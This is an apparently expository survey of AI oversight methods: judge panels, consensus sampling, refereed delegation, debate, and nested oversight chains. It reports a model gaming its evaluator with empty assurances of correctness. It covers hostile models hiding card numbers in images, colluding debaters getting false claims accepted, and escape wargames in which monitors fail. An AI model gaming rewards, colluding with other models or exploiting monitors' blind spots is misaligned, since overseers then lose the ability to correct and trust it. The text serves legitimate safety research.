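Suppose there are ten validators, with f = 1, e = 3 and u = 2. Validity requires q > 4, agreement requires 2q > 11, and progress requires q ≤ 7, so q can be 6 or 7. A threshold of 7 is safe up to e = 5. A threshold of 6 is safe only up to e = 4, but it would still let valid actions go ahead if u rose to 3.

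Now suppose seven of the honest validators share a blind spot, so e = 7. Validity then requires at least nine approvals, but a valid action is guaranteed only seven usable votes. No threshold q works, because any q low enough to let every valid action through would also let some invalid ones through.

Some threshold exists whenever n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u. When e = u = 0, these conditions reduce to the classical n > 3f. An overseer could instead treat mistaken validators as hostile and require n > 3(f + e), but with f = 1 and e = 3 that requires 13 validators. The first two conditions require only eight, even with u = 2.

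Adding validators helps only if they don't make the same mistake. In the example with e = 7, adding ten more copies of the mistaken model would raise n to 20 and e to 17. Validity would then need 19 approvals, but only 17 usable votes would be guaranteed. Adding ten validators that never made this mistake would leave e at 7, and any threshold from 11 to 17 would work if u stayed at 2.

### Estimating shared errors without trusted labels

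To set q this way, an overseer needs a value for e, and the votes don't provide one. He and Yu prove this with a version of the two-worlds argument. The same signed approvals could come from validators who correctly approve a valid action or from validators who all mistakenly approve an invalid one.

Afrin and Shihab prove the equivalent result for scores. If three judges give an answer 8, 8 and 9 out of 10, its true quality could be 8, with small errors, or 5, with all three judges about three points too generous. The differences between the judges are the same in both cases. Disagreement reveals the errors that judges don't share, which averaging already reduces.

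Unlabelled votes give a lower limit on the number of errors. If ten validators split seven to three on whether an action is valid, at least three are wrong. But a safe threshold requires an upper limit, and a unanimous vote doesn't provide one, because all ten validators could be wrong.

An overseer can avoid labelling cases by hand by using a program to check the answers, or by deliberately creating invalid cases, such as a valid access policy with a rule-breaking permission added. The researchers He and Yu recommend both kinds of test. These tests still depend on an anchor, because someone has to trust the program or the rule, and they cover only the kinds of mistake that the overseer can check or thought to create.

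Rare shared failures also take many tests to rule out. If no more than e validators wrongly approve any of 500 random invalid cases, the overseer can be 95% confident only that more than e would do so in less than 0.6% of such cases. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3 million cases. Even then, the estimate fails if an attacker learns what kinds of requests the validators wrongly approve and submits those. Estimates also go out of date, so He and Yu suggest repeating the tests every 30 days and whenever a validator's model changes. They report no measurements of e.

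Using a stronger AI judge in place of labels distorts the estimate because that judge makes errors too. If it scores an answer two points too low, every other judge appears to be two points too generous, which looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that comparing the panel with two reference judges can correct for this if the references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. Such references may be hard to find. In their tests, scores from two reference models of different families had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions, so at least one of the two measured quality poorly on the open-ended questions.

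### Accepting only what several models would produce

Even a careful judge can't spot some bad outputs, so relying on judges won't always work. For example, an image model can hide a stolen card number in a picture that looks ordinary. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose comparing how likely several models are to produce the same output. An output that only one model would plausibly produce is suspicious, even if nobody can see anything wrong with it.

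Suppose there are k models and the overseer believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm works like this:

1. Choose one of the models at random and have it generate an output y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would generate y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
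4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

With three models and s = 2, suppose the models would generate y with probabilities 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. The two smallest average 0.009 and all three average 0.010, so the algorithm accepts y 90% of the time. Now suppose one of the three models is hostile and has a 50% chance of producing an output that each safe model would produce with probability 0.0001. The two smallest probabilities average 0.0001 and all three average about 0.167, so the algorithm accepts that output about 0.06% of the time.

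**The safety guarantee.** The chance that a given round produces y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest, which can't be more than the average for any s safe models. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds gives

chance of an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

If two safe models each produce something unsafe one time in a million and R = 20, the limit is 20 in a million, whatever the third model does. The algorithm doesn't need a definition of "unsafe", because the limit holds for any set of outputs.

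The algorithm needs most of the models to be safe in order to give answers, but not to stay within the safety limit. Hostile models can assign zero probability to everything a safe model would say. If there are at least s of them, the s smallest probabilities for each safe answer are all zero, and the algorithm rejects it. Kalai and colleagues therefore require s > k/2 to limit abstention.

The safe models must also overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never produce the same output. Suppose two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%. For any output, the second-smallest of the three probabilities is at least as large as the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. The average of the two smallest is at least half of that, so each round succeeds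 with a probability of at least 0.2/2 = 0.1. The chance of abstaining is therefore at most

0.9^R.

This is 12% for R = 20 and 1% for R = 44, but raising R also raises the limit on risk.

The main practical obstacle is too little overlap between models. Two good models can word a long answer in many ways, and their overlap may shrink exponentially with the answer's length, so the method is better suited to short, constrained answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. It also can't correct errors that the safe models share. If each gives an unsafe answer to some question 10% of the time, the limit on the method's rate of unsafe answers is already 100% at R = 10. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against a secret trigger planted in a minority of models than against a jailbreak that works on most of them.

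A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The algorithm would probably abstain much more if the safe sources were two separately trained models.

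### The price of always answering

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. After R rejections, it shortlists up to s rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the output with the largest total.

If Z is the chance that a round of the original algorithm succeeds, this adds a term to the limit on risk:

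(1 − Z)^R × chance that the fallback returns something unsafe.

The paper treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. That is true only if Z isn't tiny. In the example with 20% overlap and R = 20, the first factor can reach 12%. If the fallback is unsafe half the time, the extra risk can reach 6%, compared with the original limit of 20 in a million. Hostile models can also influence the fallback directly. If R is no larger than s, every rejected output makes the short list, and k − s hostile models can give one of their own outputs the largest total.

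In the paper's experiments, the unsafe models were simulated, and an answer counted as safe if a safe model had produced it. Subtracting the reported shares of safe answers and abstentions from 100% gives the share that came from unsafe models:

| Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Version without abstention | 83% | 17% | 0% |
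| Consensus sampling, unsafe models colluding | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Version without abstention, unsafe models colluding | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The new version returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models, but a larger share of the answers users received came from safe models than with the old version, especially when the unsafe models colluded. The choice between the two depends on how much harm an abstention does. If an overseer can pass unanswered questions to a trusted person, abstaining is often worth the delay.

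### Training a model against a panel

Shared errors do more damage when developers use a panel's scores as a training signal, because training searches for whatever scores well. A simpler form of the same pressure is to generate K answers and keep the one that the panel rates highest. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most

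√(2σ² log(K)/k_eff)

on average, apart from any constant bias. For σ = 1 and K = 32, this limit is 2.6 with one judge and 0.9 with nine independent ones. With nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is still 2.0.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five AI judges on 120 school mathematics problems, each with 32 candidate answers from a weak model. Selecting answers by the judges' average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates. Individual judges averaged nearly three percentage points lower than the panel. None of the more elaborate ways of weighting the judges clearly selected more correct answers than a plain average. Earlier studies they cite also found that panels of reward models often reduce this kind of exploitation, especially if the models already differ before they learn from preferences, but some failures still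 got past every model in the panel.

Training a model on a panel's scores can also work less well than training it on the scores of the panel's best member. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model to answer medical questions, using AI judges to score its answers. Training on the average score of two judges gave 0.307 on a health benchmark, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. The panel's result rose to 0.347 when training ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most. The best version also gave more weight to confident scores and reached 0.364, but one of its two training judges also graded the benchmark. On science questions with known answers, its advantage over the best single judge was much smaller (41.2% to 40.6%).

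Dropping disputed answers can't remove errors the judges share, and a model may learn to exploit them. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics without giving it the answers. Its reward depended on how likely an evaluator was to say "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. The model evaluated its own work at first, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer must be right.

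The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the model itself and three others that didn't change during training. The reward became smoother, but the same collapse followed. The model found formulaic solutions with wrong answers that most of the evaluators accepted. A fully separate panel might have lasted longer, since one of the four evaluators was the model in training.

A small number of known answers worked much better. When the evaluator was given the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. Part of the reason so few were enough is probably that the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", so a solution that gets a 99% "Yes" scores −0.01 and one that gets 0.1% scores −6.9. An evaluator given the answer can confidently reject an empty assurance, and one such rejection lowers the model's reward far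 more than making an already convincing solution slightly more convincing can raise it.

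## Debate and chains of trusted overseers

Majority votes, quorums and panels all depend on how many sources are honest. An overseer who can check one small piece of the work needs only one honest source, however many others are lying. When two sources disagree, the overseer can make them narrow the dispute until it is small enough to check. The method began as a way to check computers that run programs for other people, and AI researchers have adapted it to debates between AI models.

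### Finding the step where two computers part ways

*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) considers a client with a weak computer who sends the same long program to several servers. If the servers return different results, the client acts as referee.

Suppose the program takes 1,024 steps. After each step the computer is in some *state*, meaning everything in its memory. Two servers start in the same state and finish in different ones, so somewhere there is a step that they both begin in the same state and end in different states. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, in *VerSum*, describe how the referee finds it by binary search. Say the servers' states match up to step 700 and differ from step 701 onwards:

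1. The referee asks both servers for their state after step 512. The states match, so the referee turns to the second half.
2. The states after step 768 differ, so the range is now 512 to 768.
3. The states after step 640 match, so the range is 640 to 768.

Each question halves the range. After ten questions (2¹⁰ = 1,024), the referee knows that the servers agree on the state after step 700 and disagree on the state after step 701. The referee runs step 701 and rejects the server that got it wrong. A program of a million steps would take 20 questions.

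States can be very large, so the servers send a *hash* of each one, a short fingerprint that in practice no other state shares. Once a server has sent a hash, it can't substitute a different state later. A lying server's states might diverge from the honest ones more than once, but the search only has to find one point where they diverge.

An honest server never loses one of these contests. If n servers return n different results, n − 1 contests eliminate all but the honest one, so the client can tolerate f = n − 1 hostile servers, even if they all cooperate. The anchor is the referee's ability to run a single step correctly, on a program and an input that everyone accepts. If all the servers return the same wrong result, the referee checks nothing because there is no dispute.

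### Refereeing the training of a neural network

A developer who rents computers to train a model has the same problem, since a lazy provider could skip some of the training and a malicious one could plant a hidden behaviour. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to this case. The referee finds the training step where two providers diverge, then the first operation within that step where their results differ, such as one matrix multiplication. Running that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

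Hashing a large model after every training step would be slow, so each provider saves perhaps 20 checkpoints. In a dispute, the providers repeat only the twentieth of the training where they diverged, saving 20 finer checkpoints, and so on. The repeated work adds up to

1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … = 1/19,

or about 5% of the original training.

Honest providers must also get exactly the same numbers, or the referee will find disputes where nobody lied. Ordinary hardware doesn't ensure this, because computers round as they add and different chips add in different orders, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which made a small language model about 60% slower to train and run. Even so, the whole scheme takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program once, while a cryptographic proof of correctness takes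 at least 10,000 times as much.

### Settling a dispute with one experiment

Rerunning a step can't show whether a model's predictions are true. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives the example of a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction requires expensive laboratory work. Two better-equipped parties, called provers, offer to help, and one of them is honest.

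The researcher picks proteins at random. For each one, the provers report what both models predict, and for some they also report the true result. If the provers disagree about anything, the researcher checks one of the disputed values and accepts everything reported by the prover who got it right. The researcher then chooses the model with fewer errors. The whole procedure requires at most one experiment.

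The researcher needs that experiment because, by the two-worlds argument, the provers' reports alone can't show which of them is honest. If the models differ on only one protein in a thousand, the researcher would need about a thousand random experiments to find a case that separates them, but can find one directly from the provers' disagreement.

### From computations to arguments

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the model that wins.

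Suppose one model has written a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value. The author traces through the function to defend it, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the code.

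The 2018 paper also proved that a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer could answer with a limited amount of memory, even if the computer would need an exponentially long time. The method resembles the referee's binary search. One debater states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through, and the other chooses which half to dispute. A hundred rounds narrow about 10³⁰ steps down to one, which is the only step the judge has to get right. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, because the honest debater must know the state in the middle of a computation that no real machine could finish.

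*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes OpenAI's 2019 research on debate, which added *cross-examination*. A debater questions a separate copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so a liar has to keep its story consistent without knowing what its other copies have said.

### When the honest side has limited time

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) asks what a debate can guarantee when the honest debater has only realistic computing power. In its simplest protocol, debater A writes out a complete argument, debater B points to one step as a mistake, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

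This version assumes that every question put to the judge has a fixed answer. When people disagree on a question, A instead predicts how they will answer. Suppose A leaves a study out of a review of caffeine and learning because of a flaw in its methods. A predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree about the flaw. If B disputes this, the judge asks some raters, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

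How accurate A's prediction must be depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's answers. If changing the probability of every answer by up to δ changes the probability of the conclusion by at most Kδ, the number of judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. The number can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol allows A's prediction to be off by about 1/600, and the judge has to collect about 20 million ratings to settle one dispute. A practical version would have to accept a much weaker guarantee.

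The debater must also be able to write an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time, and some correct conclusions may have no such argument. Nor does the theorem cover a judge who is consistently wrong about certain questions, a case Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open. Suppose an argument has 1,000 correct steps and the judge would wrongly reject ten of them. The judge is right about 99% of the steps, but a dishonest critic who knows the judge's weak spots can point to one of those ten every time, so high average accuracy isn't enough when an opponent chooses the question.

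### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out the whole argument gives up much of debate's appeal, which was that debaters had to expand only the disputed part. But expanding only that part also has a weakness, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can break a false claim into smaller claims so that neither side can find the false one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Debater A claims that x is prime, which would mean no number from 2 to the square root of x divides it. A splits those numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

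B knows that one of the ten claims is false but can only guess which range to dispute. A then divides the chosen range into ten more, and B guesses again. After three rounds, there is only a one in a thousand chance that B's chosen range contains the factor. Otherwise, A ends up defending a true claim and wins, although both debaters know that the original claim is false.

Elizabeth Barnes and other researchers had come across such arguments by accident in earlier debate experiments. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because A would have to write out every division, which is impossible for a number this large.

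### Prover–estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol, a *prover*, Alice, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. An *estimator*, Bob, gives each a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. In each round, she gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. The last round uses human judgment.

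In the example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and give each range a 90% chance of being clear. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob has neutralised the argument without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this on average against any prover, using a limited multiple of the prover's computing power. Bob's probabilities only need to be accurate enough that Alice can't gain from their errors.

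Honest provers also find it harder to win, because Bob can spread small doubts over a true argument too. To win, the prover needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being changed, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. Overturning that conclusion requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all of ten claims to be true has ρ = 10, because ten separate doubts of 10% can add up to certainty that one of the claims is false.

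An honest prover also needs to know the answer to every smaller claim. If she does, and her argument is stable, she wins at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average in a debate with d levels of smaller claims. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is about 0.0002, while the reward in the last round alone can be as large as 1. A developer might therefore need millions of debates to tell an honest prover's small advantage from chance. The limit on Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of claims at each level, increasing by a factor of about 65,000 when that number goes from five to ten.

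The paper also proves that training should lead to correct answers if it reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. The conditions are strict. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, guaranteeing that 95% of answers are correct requires suitable arguments for all but about two questions in a million.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the six authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition given here. The corrected protocol solves half of the problem, since a dishonest prover can no longer win by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. But an honest prover with a true and fragile argument also loses, because the estimator can't tell her argument from a false one.

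### The judge as anchor, and debaters who collude

In all these protocols, the anchor is a trusted judge who can settle one narrow claim. Debate lets that judge decide much larger questions, but it doesn't make the judge trustworthy. If an AI model replaces the human judge, the overseer needs a separate reason to trust that model.

The guarantees also depend on someone opposing false claims. If both debaters want the judge to accept a false claim, B can stay silent or dispute a step that is correct, and the judge finds nothing wrong. The danger is greatest after training. In the design for doubly-efficient debate, people judge debates only while the models are learning. Once the models are in use, the system accepts A's answer unless B objects, so colluding models can get a false answer accepted if B stays silent.

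Training tries to prevent collusion by making one debater's gain the other's loss. Canetti and colleagues note that refereed protocols often seem to work even when neither side is honest, as long as the two have opposing goals. They add that a company already uses one of these protocols with providers who compete for payment. But as with peer prediction, these rewards don't deter models that gain more from a shared lie, and two copies of one model would share any hidden goal. An overseer can reduce the risk by checking a random sample of the answers that B didn't dispute.

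*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater because debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which the paper argues may not be realistic. It proves that a judge can verify a long computation by questioning a single untrusted model, provided the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgments were wrong. A second proof covers judgments that follow a simple mathematical formula, but human opinions are unlikely to follow one.

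### Do debates help people find the truth?

The proofs assume that a judge can settle the last narrow claim. Experiments are needed to show whether real judges do better with a debate than without one, and the answer depends on what debate is compared with.

Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one model. In several studies from 2023 and 2024, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and judges did better with debates. A judge who always trusted such a consultant would be right only 50% of the time. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it thinks is correct. A judge who always trusts a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, which is much harder for debate to beat.

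Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, used this harder comparison. They asked people without specialist training to choose between two answers to questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people could talk to an AI model before answering. Half also saw a one-turn debate, in which the model wrote an argument for each answer. In a second, longer experiment, 106 freelancers each saw the model's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got advice from the model on what to look up.

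| Experiment | Model alone | People with the model | People with the model and extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn debates (GPT-3.5) | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Research advice (GPT-4) | 75% | 74% | 73% |

With either kind of help, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer from the model. In the second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The advice was also poor. For questions the model had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

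Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study in which people working with an AI model did better than either the model or people alone. On its factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6). The researchers suggest that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy improves scores but doesn't catch a model that lies about something the person doesn't know.

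These results are stronger evidence against simple forms of help than against debate. In theory, debate helps because debaters can answer false arguments and narrow the dispute to a point that the judge can check. Neither was possible in these debates, which had only one turn. The models were also old. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

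Debate also needs critics who can find errors. In *FindTheFlaws* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested AI models from 2024 and 2025 on expert-checked solutions to difficult problems, some of them flawed. The models had to say whether each solution was flawed and name the error. In 80% of flawed answers to medical questions, the best model named the error that experts had found, compared with 34% for a single clinician. On graduate-level science questions, the best result was 69%.

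The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them, and human programmers did so in 26%, partly because experts often disagreed about what the flaw was. Some models were nearly as good as the best models at detecting that a solution was wrong but much worse at identifying the error. In a debate, such a critic is like the debater who knows that x isn't prime but can't find a factor.

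### Overseers for overseers

Even with debate, a judge may be too far behind the strongest models to follow their arguments. *Nested oversight* tries to close the gap in stages. People check a model slightly more capable than the systems they already trust. If that model passes, it checks a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had language models of different abilities play four games, with one side as overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight. Each model received an Elo rating for each role, the kind of score used in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

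1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then related these ratings to general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, and estimated the chance that nested oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 Arena points above the first overseer. At that gap, visitors to the site would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

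| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one hostile player among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work much better than the alternatives, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, judges improved as their general ability rose, while debaters' ability to mislead them stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did because more capable models wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better.

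The percentages are rough. The models were following instructions to play a part, not really trying to escape, and the estimates assume that linear trends continue. The estimates also depend on Chatbot Arena scores, which a few votes can change.

### How success compounds along a chain

Every link in the chain has to hold. If there are three and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds with probability

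0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. Ten such links would succeed only 35% of the time. For a three-link chain to be 99% reliable, each link would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

More links can still be better, because each overseer then faces a smaller gap. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage against opponents of equal general ability, every point of general ability adds a point of skill in both roles, and the total gap is 600 points. The formula used by Engels and colleagues then gives:

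| Links | Success of each link | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 76% | 44% |
| 4 | 81% | 43% |
| 5 | 83% | 40% |

A chain of three links is best here, but it still fails more than half the time. If overseers have no advantage against opponents of equal ability, a single link is best, because a longer chain's chance of success is the product of several chances that are all below one half.

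Multiplying the chances assumes that the links are independent, meaning that each link's chance of success doesn't depend on what happened at the others. Real links may not be independent. The chain of three 90% links succeeds 90% of the time if the same blind spot causes every failure, but only 70% of the time if no two links ever fail together. Tests of AI panels found that models often share errors, so failures may well coincide.

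In a worse case, an overseer passes its check with a small undetected fault that makes it less able to check the next model. If the chance of success falls from 90% at the first link to 80% at the second and 70% at the third, the chain succeeds only about half the time. Testing each link separately with a sound overseer wouldn't reveal this decline, which appears only when the links work together.

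The risk also grows if developers must repeat the process for each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues consider the case where a single failure means permanent loss of control. If each generation needs a new chain with a 73% chance of success, the chance that all three chains succeed over three generations is about 39%.
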